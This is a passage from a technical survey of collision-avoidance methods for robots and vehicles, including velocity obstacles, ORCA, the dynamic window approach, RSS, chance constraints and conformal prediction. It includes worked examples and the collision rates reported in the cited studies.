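Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* that, for discs at constant velocity, this shortened velocity obstacle contains exactly the velocities that fail the closest-approach test over τ seconds. The one-step clearance test is therefore equivalent to a velocity-obstacle test with a horizon of one step. With a horizon of 1 s, the permitted actions are sidestep, creep and stop. With 1.2 s, they are sidestep and stop, and with 1.4 s or longer, only sidestep is permitted.

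With several neighbours, the forbidden set is the union of their velocity obstacles. The remaining velocities can form separate regions. Fiorini and Shiller classify these regions by whether the robot passes in front of each neighbour, passes behind it or moves away from it. This gives at most 3ᵐ regions for m neighbours, though they usually found far fewer. They then keep only the velocities that the robot's motors can reach within the next interval.

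Their motorway simulation shows how much the choice within this set matters. A car in the left-hand lane had to reach an exit on the right past two other vehicles. A search over sequences of manoeuvres found a 3.5 s route. Always choosing the fastest safe velocity straight towards the exit took 6.07 s, because the car slowed down to let a vehicle pass. Choosing the fastest safe velocity within a set angle of the exit took 3.56 s, but when one of the other vehicles drove faster, the same rule made the car miss the exit, though it still avoided a collision.

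Navigators in ports have used this kind of construction since at least 1903, and it is still used at sea. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) starts from the velocity obstacle and the reachable velocities. COLREGs are the international rules for avoiding collisions between ships.

### Curves, braking and measurement errors

The basic velocity obstacle assumes that the other agent moves in a straight line. On a bend, cars in the inner and outer lanes can therefore appear to be on a collision course, although both will follow the road. *From NLVO to NAO* (Stern and Shiller, 2025) replaces the straight line with the obstacle's predicted path. A robot that starts at the origin and keeps a constant velocity collides at time t if it reaches the enlarged obstacle at its predicted position. Dividing every point of the enlarged obstacle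 by t gives the velocities that lead to a collision at that time, and the union of these velocities over all t is the forbidden set.

The basic version also assumes that the agent can change its velocity instantly. In the table above, the stop action leaves 0.40 m of clearance because the agent stands still from the start of the step. If the agent is already walking towards the pedestrian at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it covers 0.25 m before stopping, which reduces the clearance to 0.15 m. If it brakes at 1 m/s², the bodies touch after 0.9 s. Stern and Shiller therefore also derive acceleration obstacles, the sets of constant accelerations that lead to a collision from the agent's current velocity.

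Measurement errors reduce the clearance too. If the agent's sensors may be wrong by up to 0.1 m in relative position and 0.2 m/s in relative velocity, the true gap after one second could be 0.3 m smaller than the computed one. Sidestep and stop would still pass with about 0.1 m to spare, but creep would fail.

To account for such errors, Dietrich and colleagues enlarge the body to cover the position error, then widen the velocity obstacle to cover the velocity error. In a simulated crossing, the ordinary velocity obstacle contained none of the planning craft's possible true velocities, although 19% of 10,000 sampled true states led to a collision. The enlarged version contained 53% of those velocities. But across five types of encounter, it marked at least 99.9% of the samples as dangerous, including one in which about 2% of them led to a collision. It had no time limit, which probably made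 it more cautious than a one-step planner needs to be. Even so, a test that covers every possible error can leave a planner with very few permitted actions.

### ORCA and the shared correction

Two robots that both use velocity obstacles can oscillate between courses. Each turns far enough to avoid the collision alone. At the next step, each finds that the other has moved aside, so its original course looks safe again and both turn back. Jur van den Berg and co-authors proposed reciprocal velocity obstacles to prevent this. Each robot makes only part of the turn needed to avoid the collision and relies on the other to make the rest.

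Stern and Shiller call this account of the oscillation misleading. They attribute the oscillation to inconsistent selection of the avoiding velocity, and add that a robot need not complete its whole avoidance manoeuvre in every step. Their objection is reasonable, because a rule that favours the previous step's choice can also damp the oscillation. CADRL did something similar by averaging the other agent's velocity over half a second. But sharing the correction also lets two agents choose independently and still end up with compatible velocities.

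ORCA, the later method by van den Berg and co-authors that CADRL was compared with, makes this precise. Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues (2024), in *AVOCADO*, derive it as a special case of a more general rule. Let v be the planning agent's velocity and v₀ the other agent's, and suppose that v − v₀ would lead to a collision within τ seconds. Let u be the smallest change in this relative velocity that takes it to the edge of the forbidden region, and let n be a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The two agents together have to supply u. In ORCA each supplies half, so the planning agent may choose any new velocity v′ for which

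(v′ − (v + u/2)) · n ≥ 0.

This condition permits everything on one side of a straight line, which is called a half-plane. The other agent applies the mirror-image condition to its own new velocity, v₀′:

(v₀′ − (v₀ − u/2)) · (−n) ≥ 0.

Adding the two conditions gives

((v′ − v₀′) − (v − v₀ + u)) · n ≥ 0.

The new relative velocity therefore lies on or beyond the line that touches the forbidden region at its nearest edge point. The region is convex, so all of it lies on the near side of the line, and the new relative velocity can at most touch its edge.

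In the pedestrian example with a horizon of 2 s, the smallest correction u has a length of 0.6 m/s. Left and right are equally good in an exactly head-on meeting. If each party turns to its own left, u is about (−0.18, 0.57). The agent's velocity changes from (1, 0) to (0.91, 0.29), and the pedestrian's from (−1, 0) to (−0.91, −0.29). Each turns by about 17° and slows to 0.95 m/s, and their bodies just touch after one second. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use a safety radius that can be larger than the robot, which would leave a gap between the bodies.

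The agent's half-plane contains every velocity whose sideways part is at least 0.31 times its forward part. Forward and creep fail this condition, sidestep passes, and stop lies on the half-plane's boundary. Stop is acceptable only because the rule assumes that the pedestrian will also turn. If the pedestrian keeps walking without turning, they will hit the stopped agent after 1.4 s.

ORCA guarantees that the agents will not collide for τ seconds under these conditions:

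- Both agents use the rule with the same horizon and turn to matching sides.
- They measure each other's position, velocity and size correctly.
- They can adopt their new velocities at once and keep them.
- Each agent has a velocity within its speed limit that satisfies the half-planes of all its neighbours.

ORCA projects the agent's preferred velocity onto the permitted set, selecting the closest velocity that satisfies all the half-plane constraints. A planner with leaf values could keep the same permitted set but choose the velocity with the best score instead.

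### When the half-planes do not meet

In a crowd there may be no velocity that satisfies every neighbour's half-plane. Suppose one neighbour's condition requires the agent to move right at 0.3 m/s or more, while another's requires it to move left at 0.1 m/s or more. ORCA then selects the velocity that comes closest to satisfying both, which here is 0.1 m/s to the right and falls short of each condition by 0.2 m/s. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues call this the "least unsafe" velocity.

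At that point the constraint is no longer hard, just as with slack variables, and the planner executes a velocity that violates it. The guarantee no longer applies, although the robot may well get through unharmed if the other agents give way by more than their share.

An empty intersection does not prove that a collision is unavoidable either, because each half-plane removes some safe velocities along with the dangerous ones. For example, once the agent and the pedestrian have settled on turning left, the agent's half-plane rules out the same sidestep to the right, even though it would be just as safe if the pedestrian walked straight on. With many neighbours, these exclusions can leave no permitted velocity even when some velocities lie outside all the exact velocity obstacles.

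### The dynamic window approach

Wheeled robots often can't choose an arbitrary velocity. Their motors limit how quickly they speed up and turn, and many have to drive along arcs. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1997) start from these limits in *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*. An action in their method is a forward speed and a turning rate, which together define an arc.

*Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) describes a planner whose steps follow an order close to that of the constrained decision rule. The planner starts with the dynamic window, the set of velocities that the robot can reach within a short interval. It discards those from which the robot could not stop safely, then picks the velocity with the highest score from the rest.

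Patel, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *DWA-RL*, give the equations. A robot that drives at 0.5 m/s and can change its speed by 0.5 m/s² can reach any speed between 0.375 and 0.625 m/s in a quarter of a second. A forward speed v is admissible if

v ≤ √(2 × dist × b),

where dist is the distance to the nearest obstacle along the arc and b is the braking rate. A similar limit applies to turning. At a braking rate of 0.5 m/s², for instance, a speed of 0.95 m/s requires 0.90 m of free space ahead. Fox and colleagues drove their robot RHINO at up to that speed in places with people in them.

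The score is a weighted sum of progress towards the goal, distance to the nearest obstacle, and speed. The progress term serves as a leaf value, but a poor one if it measures only how directly the robot heads for its goal. In front of a U-shaped wall, such a term steers the robot into the dead end and does not steer it back out. Oliver Brock and Oussama Khatib extended the method with a function that measures the remaining distance to the goal around the known obstacles. A position inside the dead end then gets a low value even if the straight-line distance to the goal is short. This extension changes the ranking of the permitted velocities but not the admissibility test.

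The stopping test works poorly with moving obstacles because it uses only their current positions. In the pedestrian example, the agent has 1.4 m of free space ahead. With a braking rate of 1 m/s², the formula permits speeds of up to 1.67 m/s, so moving forward at 1 m/s is admissible. But an agent that does so collides after 0.7 s, and even one that starts braking immediately collides after 0.9 s. Patel and colleagues also observe that the method has trouble with moving obstacles.

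Their own planner, DWA-RL, keeps the dynamic window but drops the stopping test. It uses recent obstacle positions to calculate a collision cost for every reachable velocity, and a neural network trained with rewards picks a velocity. The robot's physical limits remain hard constraints, but collisions are penalized rather than forbidden. Patel and colleagues report a 33% lower collision rate than the original method among moving obstacles. This is evidence for using information about motion, but it doesn't show whether the stopping test itself hindered the original method.

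### A list of actions or a continuous set

CADRL scored 35 velocities per decision, and the later planner by Chen, Hu and colleagues scored 80. Checking 80 actions against ten neighbours takes 800 clearance calculations, each only a few lines of arithmetic. Computing the leaf values with a neural network takes much longer, so it makes sense to run the clearance test first and score only the actions that pass.

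Gaps between the listed actions can make the planner miss a way through, but they do not make it less safe, because it tests every action it might carry out. Suppose two people stand 2 m ahead with their centres 1.6 m apart. The agent can pass between them with 0.2 m to spare on each side if its direction lies within a window of about 11°. With 16 directions, spaced 22.5° apart, the planner has about a 50% chance of having one in the window. To guarantee one, it would need 32 directions, or 160 actions at five speeds each. CADRL's ten random velocities help a little, since the planner may find an opening at one step that it missed at the step before.

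A planner's list of permitted actions can therefore be empty in a state that still has safe actions. This happened after the agent crept towards the pedestrian, when all four of its original actions led to a collision but backing away would have avoided one. A planner with an empty list should try a finer list of candidate actions before it stops or gives up.

Continuous methods avoid the gaps that sampling leaves between candidate actions, but they often simplify the permitted set. ORCA's half-planes keep the calculation fast but exclude some safe velocities. They also suit its simple objective of staying close to a preferred velocity. But a learned leaf value can have several peaks within the permitted set, and finding the highest one usually requires going back to sampling.

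Fiorini and Shiller combine the two approaches by computing the exact safe set and then laying a grid over it. Every candidate is therefore safe, and the planner can place some in each separate piece of the set, including the narrow ones. This requires more geometry than testing a fixed list, because the pieces change shape at every step.

### Learning to predict the safe region

All of these tests except the stopping test need the position and velocity of each neighbour. In a dense crowd, people hide one another from the robot's sensors, and tracking often fails. In *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the safe velocities directly from five successive laser scans. During training, a simulator supplied the true positions and velocities of all obstacles, and a program computed the correct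 answer from the resulting velocity obstacles.

The network outputs a lowest and a highest safe speed for each of 360 directions, but some directions have two separate safe ranges. When a person crosses the robot's path, the robot may be safe passing slowly behind them or quickly in front, but not at speeds in between. In such cases, Wu and colleagues keep only the slower range in the training data, partly because the robot's learned gait may not reach the higher speeds reliably, and partly to discourage aggressive behaviour. The network's output therefore excludes some safe velocities even when its prediction is perfect.

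VOP-Nav passes the predicted region to a second network that controls the legs, and training penalises that network for speeds outside the region. Its developers decided against using the region as a strict constraint, because prediction errors could make the robot too cautious or leave it without a feasible movement. Xie and Dames (2023), in *DRL-VO*, had already used velocity obstacles in a training reward to discourage headings likely to end in a collision.

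A designer could still use a learned region for masking, and no leaf value could then outweigh it. But the mask would enforce a prediction of safety that can be wrong, and choosing the best-scoring action makes this worse. Suppose that 10 of 80 candidate velocities lead to a collision and that the network wrongly passes each of them with a probability of 1%. If these errors were independent, at least one colliding velocity would get through in about 10% of decisions, and it may be the one with the highest score, as forward was in the pedestrian example. The designer therefore needs to know how often the network is wrong about the highest-scoring velocities, as well as its average error.

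Methods that use exact geometry can fail in other ways. Wu and colleagues compared VOP-Nav with a version of ORCA that received the true position and velocity of every obstacle and took full responsibility for avoiding them.

| Simulated setting | Collisions, ORCA | Timeouts, ORCA | Collisions, VOP-Nav | Timeouts, VOP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training arena | 14.1% | 50.8% | 18.9% | 2.7% |
| Forest | 11.3% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
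| Office | 8.8% | 43.5% | 14.9% | 4.0% |
| Crowded square | 19.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% | 0.7% |
| Slow traffic | 2.3% | 31.1% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

ORCA collided less often in three of the five settings, but in those three it also ran out of time in 31% to 51% of the trials. With twice as much time, its collision rate rose to 22.7% in the training arena and 13.1% in the office, so its original rates were lower partly because it left many journeys unfinished.

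Better predictions would help VOP-Nav only in some environments. When a version used the exact safe region, its collision rate was about five percentage points lower in the training arena but nearly four points higher in the crowded square.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons why ORCA collided despite its perfect information. Obstacles that did not give way sometimes left it with no safe velocity. It also sent its commands to a separate walking controller, which needed time to carry them out, so the robot did not always move at the velocity that had passed the test.

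## What the other agents are assumed to do

Checking an action for collisions requires the positions of the other agents during the step. Sensors cannot measure future positions, so the planner relies on an assumption about how the agents move. The hard constraint excludes only the actions that are unsafe under that assumption.

The table applies six assumptions to the pedestrian who walks towards the agent from two metres away. The figures in the last four rows are invented for illustration.

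| Assumption about the pedestrian | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Keeps walking straight at 1 m/s | Sidestep, creep, stop |
| Makes half of the avoiding turn, as in ORCA with a 2 s horizon | Sidestep, stop |
| May move in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s | None |
| Speeds up, slows down or turns at no more than 0.5 m/s² | Sidestep, stop |
| Swerves into the sidestep with a probability of 20%, when the planner accepts a risk of 5% | Creep, stop |
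| Ends up within 0.3 m of the forecast position in 95% of cases | Sidestep, stop |

All six rule out forward, but they disagree about the rest.

### Constant velocity

The clearance test and the basic velocity obstacle assume that the other agent keeps its velocity. The error in this forecast grows with the square of time. A pedestrian who accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² is 1 m from the predicted position after one second, but only 1 cm from it after a tenth of a second. A planner with very short steps therefore has an almost exact forecast for each step, but it checks very little of the future.

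The assumption can also be too cautious. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a driver who will change lanes only if everybody else can carry on undisturbed. In dense traffic, a large enough gap may never appear, and the driver ends up blocking the road. People can merge because they expect others to make room.

### Expecting others to make room

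ORCA assumes that other agents cooperate, so each agent makes half of the correction and relies on the other for the rest. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018, a different team from CADRL's) tested what happens when the others don't cooperate. The paper's own planner, SARL, looks one step ahead using 80 candidate velocities. Its value network learns how much weight to give each person nearby.

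Simulated people started on a circle with a radius of 4 m and walked to the opposite side. ORCA controlled their movements, with parameters that varied from person to person. People avoided one another in both the visible and invisible settings, but they avoided the robot only in the visible setting. Each planner ran on 500 random test cases in each setting.

| Planner | Collisions, visible | Collisions, invisible | Success, visible | Success, invisible | Time, visible (s) | Time, invisible (s) |
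|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0% | 57% | 99% | 43% | 12.29 | 10.86 |
| CADRL | 3% | 22% | 94% | 78% | 10.82 | 10.80 |
| LSTM-RL | 2% | 3% | 98% | 95% | 11.29 | 11.82 |
| SARL | 1% | 0% | 99% | 100% | 10.58 | 10.55 |
| LM-SARL | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 10.59 | 10.46 |

LSTM-RL feeds the people into a network with memory, one after another. LM-SARL is SARL with an added map of who is near whom.

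ORCA had no collisions in the visible setting because everyone followed the same rule and the robot's radius was increased by 0.1 m. In the invisible setting, it collided in more than half of the cases. Chen and colleagues attribute CADRL's collisions in that setting to scoring each action against one neighbour at a time. The change in SARL's collision rate from 1% to 0% is too small to mean much, and 500 runs without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

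SARL also had an advantage that a real robot lacks, because the simulator supplied the true next state during training and the planner chose its actions knowing exactly where everyone would be one step later. CADRL had trained with a straight-line forecast, so later researchers retested SARL with one too.

Chen and colleagues removed the reward's penalty for passing too close in the invisible setting, which suggests that they trained the learned planners separately for each setting. If so, SARL had already trained among people who ignored it, whereas ORCA still assumed that they would do half of the avoiding.

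A learned planner without that practice can fail just as badly. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of network in each setting and tested each version in both.

| Trained among people who | Collisions when people avoid the robot | Collisions when people ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the robot | 0.93% | 49.52% |
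| Ignore the robot | 0.08% | 2.93% |

The first network learned to rely on cooperation, although nobody had written reciprocity into it, because its training data contained nothing else. Yao and colleagues recommend training among people who ignore the robot, because some real pedestrians are distracted by their phones.

A safety guarantee that depends on other agents' behavior can also fail when tested against recorded human movements. In *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting*, Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020) replayed real pedestrian tracks from three scenes, one of them with 95 people. A method that guarantees safety if every agent respects its own share of the space collided several times in each scene, even though it planned to stay 80 cm away from people and the test counted a collision only within 40 cm.

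A planner can still use people's willingness to give way by forecasting their response to each candidate action separately. Nishimura and colleagues tested this with a real robot among five people. When the forecast ignored the robot's plans, the robot was either too cautious or unsafe, depending on how heavily it weighted risk. Forecasts that accounted for each candidate plan gave the best average performance, but the evidence is weak because there were only five runs per setting. A forecast that overestimates people's willingness to yield also makes a bad action look safe.

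### Any movement that is physically possible

A planner can avoid guessing what the other agent will do by considering everything it could do. The reachable set contains every position that the other agent could occupy at a given time, within limits on its speed or acceleration. If the pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s, the reachable set after one second is a disc with a radius of 1.5 m around the starting point. To be safe, the planning agent's centre has to be at least 0.6 m outside that disc. None of the four actions, including stopping, achieves this, so the planning agent would have to back away at 0.1 m/s or more.

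This test fails only if the other agent exceeds the limits or the sensors are wrong. SANDO, the drone planner mentioned earlier, needs such a speed limit for its proof. But the disc's area grows with the square of time. After two seconds, the same pedestrian could be anywhere within 3 m, which is enough to fill most corridors.

The approach doesn't work in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. They point out that a car surrounded by other vehicles has no such action, because it can't stop them from driving into it. To avoid being surrounded, the car would have to stay off every motorway with more than two lanes.

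Computation is another limit. A disc is easy to calculate, but Nishimura and colleagues note that Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, a method for finding exact reachable sets, quickly requires too much computation as the number of state variables grows.

Shorter steps make the test much less restrictive. In a tenth of a second, the pedestrian can move only 15 cm, and all four actions pass. An agent could then pass the test at every step and still end up so close to somebody that none of its next actions pass.

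### Reasonable behaviour on the road

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose planning for more than a single forecast of what other agents will do, but not for every movement they could make. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, which includes being ready for the ordinary mistakes of others but not for everything that is physically possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express this requirement in formulas in their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

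The basic case is one car following another. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a_accel. After that, it brakes at a rate of at least b_rear. The model assumes that the front car brakes at no more than b_front. If the speeds are v_rear and v_front, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

d = v_rear ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_rear + a_accel ρ)² / (2 b_rear) − v_front² / (2 b_front),

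or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car travels 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 m and reaches 16 m/s.
- It then needs 16² / 8 = 32 m to stop.
- The front car stops within 15² / 16 = 14.06 m.
- The required distance is 7.75 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.7 m.

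If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must keep its acceleration within the stated limit during the response time, then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops within 11.25 m, and the rear car would have needed a gap of 28.5 m. With a gap of 25.7 m, a rear car that brakes no harder than 4 m/s² could hit the stationary car at about 4.7 m/s. Assuming that the front car can brake harder makes such a collision less likely but requires a larger gap. In the extreme case, the rear car must treat the front car as already stationary, which here requires a gap of 39.75 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine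 what every driver may expect of the others.

Two cars that meet head-on share the responsibility. If each travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration, the required distance is 79.5 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for both directions. Such a proof confirms that safety follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't establish how hard the next car will brake.

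RSS suits a planner that chooses from a list of actions because the car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for the one behind. If it did, a car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front at the same time.

### A limit on the probability of a collision

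A chance constraint permits an action only if the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − β, where β is the accepted risk. The planner therefore needs a probability for each way the other agent might move. Wang and colleagues, who developed the crowd-navigation filter DiffCVaR, gave each simulated obstacle a 60% chance of continuing forwards and a 20% chance of deviating to each side. If the pedestrian moved with these probabilities, and sidestepping led to a collision whenever the pedestrian swerved to the agent's side, the sidestep would carry a 20% risk. With β set at 5%, the constraint would exclude the sidestep even though the most likely forecast shows no collision.

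DiffCVaR uses a stricter condition. Its filter requires the average safety margin over the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%, to be non-negative. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and it accounts for how bad the worst outcomes are as well as how often they occur. If the margin is normally distributed, a 5% chance constraint requires its mean to be at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero, while the CVaR condition requires 2.06. The probability of a negative margin is then at most about 2%.

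Both conditions apply to one step, and the risk accumulates over a journey. If every step has an independent 1% chance of a collision, the probability of completing 100 steps safely is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of at least one collision is about 63%. With steps of 0.1 s, those 100 steps take ten seconds. To keep the risk of the whole journey at 5%, the designer has to limit each step to 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%.

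Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their filter. If the risk at each step is at most β, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least (1 − β)ᴷ. The risks from different neighbours count towards the same β, so ten people with a risk of 0.1% each use up a limit of 1%. Their experiments use a limit of 0.5 per step, about a thousand times what a 5% limit over 100 steps would permit.

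The 63% applies to an agent that uses its full allowance at every step. Most steps carry much less risk, because nobody is near. The steps are also not independent, since a pedestrian who is looking at a phone now will probably still be looking at it a tenth of a second later. The real total may be much lower, but a limit of 1% per step does not guarantee that. The limit also means little without the length of the step, because halving the step doubles how often the agent may take the risk.

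### Measuring the forecast's errors

Chance constraints depend on accurate probabilities, while conformal prediction needs only a record of the forecaster's past errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual conformal procedure before extending it.

The designer runs the forecaster on N recorded walks that it has not seen before. For each walk, the designer notes the largest distance between the forecast and the person's true position, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For an accepted risk α, the radius is the error with the rank

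k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 errors and a risk of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.3 m, the planner permits only actions that leave at least 0.3 m of clearance from the forecast position. In the pedestrian example, it permits sidestep and stop but rejects creep.

The procedure works because the next walk is another draw from the same source as the recorded ones. Its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, counting the 99 recorded ones and its own, so it has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This guarantee does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the forecaster, although a poor forecaster results in a larger radius.

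The 95% guarantee requires the recorded walks and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The 95% is also an average over all walks, so if one person in ten is running, the radius could fail for half of the runners and still hold for 95% of people overall.

Each recorded error is the largest in a whole walk, so the 5% covers the whole walk and does not accumulate from step to step. Recording the error of each one-step forecast instead gives a smaller radius, but the 5% then applies to each step.

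Setting a very low risk requires a very large record of errors. A risk of 5% requires at least 19 errors, because with fewer the formula gives a rank that doesn't exist. A risk of one in a billion requires almost a billion. Learning from penalties has the same difficulty when accidents are very rare.

### When the agent changes how people move

Suppose a cautious robot records how people walk around it. They mostly go straight, so the forecast errors are small and the planner uses a small radius. The robot then passes closer to people, who start to swerve, and the forecast errors grow larger than those in the record. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car, whose movements don't show how they would cross if the car accelerated. The old and new walks are not exchangeable, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

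*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift because the agent causes it by reacting to its own uncertainty. Simulated tests have a similar weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a simulator can accurately predict one driving policy's accident rate and still miss an odd manoeuvre in the next policy that confuses human drivers.

One response, from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, is to repeat the measurement. They start with a radius known to be large enough, such as 2 m. They run the resulting plan, record people's movements, calculate a new radius and make a new plan. Before using that plan, they enlarge the radius by the maximum distance the change of plan could shift anyone's path. For example, if a pedestrian's path shifts by at most 0.2 m for each 1 m/s² change in the car's acceleration, and the new plan changes the acceleration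 by at most 0.5 m/s², they add 0.1 m to the radius.

This preserves the guarantee from one plan to the next, and it worked in simulations with a car and a pedestrian and with a quadcopter. But the proof assumes a known limit on how strongly people react, and nobody has such a figure for real pedestrians.

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly and give conditions under which the process stabilises. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) alternates between planning the robot's motion and calibrating forecasts that depend on that plan. The method balanced efficiency and social behaviour well in simulation, but the paper leaves cases where the planner finds no feasible plan to future work.

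Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms among the possible causes, and warns that designers can't simply reuse old calibration data afterwards.

### Tests in changed crowds

Yao and colleagues adjust the radius while the robot is moving. The radius grows whenever a person ends up outside the predicted region and shrinks slightly whenever the person ends up inside it. With a target of 10% misses and an adjustment rate of 0.1, a miss adds 9 cm and a hit removes 1 cm, so the radius settles where one forecast in ten misses. The method runs three adjustment rates side by side and favours whichever has been working best.

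The network receives the forecasts and radii as input. Training limits how far the robot intrudes into the regions over a whole journey, but nothing rules out unsafe velocities when the robot chooses one. The results therefore show the value of calibrated forecasts but do not test a hard constraint.

The simulation placed 20 people in a 12 by 12 m area. Yao and colleagues trained the networks among people who moved by ORCA and ignored the robot, then changed the crowd in three ways. In the first test, a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 m/s. In the second, people followed the social force model, in which simulated forces push them away from one another. In the third, they walked in tight groups. The table gives collision rates over 1,250 test cases, averaged over three training runs for the learned methods.

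| Planner | Usual crowd | Some people rushing | Social force model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 27.5% | 35.0% | 4.9% | 46.7% |
| CrowdNav++, an earlier learned method | 13.8% | 26.7% | 7.5% | 18.1% |
| Network without radii or cost | 7.3% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 28.9% |
| Network with radii only | 5.9% | 23.0% | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| Full method, straight-line forecast | 3.7% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
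| Full method, learned forecast | 2.9% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

Giving the network the uncertainty estimates helped only a little when some people rushed. Most of the improvement in that case came from the cost that trained it to stay out of the uncertain regions. The straight-line forecast did about as well as the learned one, which suggests that measuring a forecast's error accurately can matter more than improving the forecast. Even so, both versions of the full method collided more than three times as often when some people rushed.

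Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, retested this method under harsher changes. They also proposed a version with elliptical regions, because forecasts often miss by more in one direction than in another, and a circle has to grow in every direction to cover such errors. Their training emphasizes the worst 5% of journeys.

In the crossing test, 11 or 12 people crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 m/s. In the merging test, 10 to 14 people converged on a narrow region along the route. In the third test, three-quarters of the crowd sped up during the journey, from 0.8 to 1.8 times their normal speed. The table gives collision rates over 1,250 journeys.

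| Planner | Usual crowd | Crossing flow | Merging flow | Changing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 31.3% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 51.3% |
| CrowdNav++ | 12.4% | 39.4% | 35.1% | 45.8% |
| Method of Yao and colleagues | 2.7% | 26.8% | 19.9% | 30.1% |
| Elliptical regions | 2.2% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 24.3% |

Ellipses reduced collisions, but the planner still collided in one journey out of five, which is far from safe. Part of the reduction came from the new training. When Li and colleagues kept that training and replaced the ellipses with circles, collisions rose by 4.2 percentage points in the crossing flow but by only 0.8 when speeds changed.

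The methods struggled because of their regions, which were supposed to contain the person's true position 90% of the time. Ten seconds into the crossing test, the circles for one-step forecasts contained it only 52% of the time and the ellipses 74%. Ten seconds later, the circles again contained it 91% of the time, but their average area had grown from 1.07 to 2.06 m². An adaptive radius grows only after the region has missed the person, so it is least reliable just after people change their behaviour. Li and colleagues also capped the radius at 1 m to leave the robot room to move, but the cap removes the formal guarantee.

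DiffCVaR, which applies its limit at every step, had a collision rate of 2.6% among 20 obstacles that didn't avoid the robot, compared with 47.4% for ORCA. A filter with the same kind of condition but a fixed risk level and no learning collided in 45.4% of runs, often because no action satisfied its constraints. In a further comparison, holding DiffCVaR's extra distance constant raised its collision rate to 14.0%, and holding constant how it divided the risk among its neighbours raised it to 7.6%.

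Wang and colleagues also tested DiffCVaR in conditions it had not been trained on. It collided in 7.8% of runs with 30 obstacles and 3.2% of runs with larger obstacles, compared with 57.6% and 50.4% for a learned planner without a filter. These tests changed the number and size of the obstacles but not how they moved, and the simulator still gave the filter the true probabilities of their movements. The tests therefore do not show how DiffCVaR would perform around people whose behaviour it forecasts incorrectly.

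## Actions that are safe now and unsafe later

A planner that checks only one step ahead can steer into a collision even if its forecast is perfect. A wall is the simplest example, because it never moves and its future position is therefore known.

### Braking for a wall

Suppose an agent drives at 1.5 m/s towards a wall 1.2 m away. Each step lasts 0.25 s, and the agent can brake at no more than 1 m/s². If it keeps its speed, it covers 0.375 m during the step and ends up 0.825 m from the wall. It doesn't collide within the step, so the one-step test permits the action.

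However, at speed v and braking rate b, the agent needs v²/(2b) to stop, which is 1.125 m here. Even if it brakes fully from the next step onwards, it hits the wall at about 0.77 m/s.

The one-step test permits the same speed again at 0.825 m and at 0.45 m. It reveals the problem only at 0.075 m, three steps after the agent's mistake. By then every available action causes a collision within the step, so the permitted set is empty.

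To avoid this, the planner has to add the distance covered during the step to the distance needed for braking afterwards. The sum must not exceed the distance d to the wall:

vΔt + v²/(2b) ≤ d.

Solving for v gives

v ≤ √(b²Δt² + 2bd) − bΔt,

which is about 1.32 m/s in this example. (The stopping test in the dynamic window approach leaves out vΔt and would permit 1.55 m/s.)

The agent is already driving faster than 1.32 m/s, so it has to brake during this step. All four actions in the table pass the one-step test.

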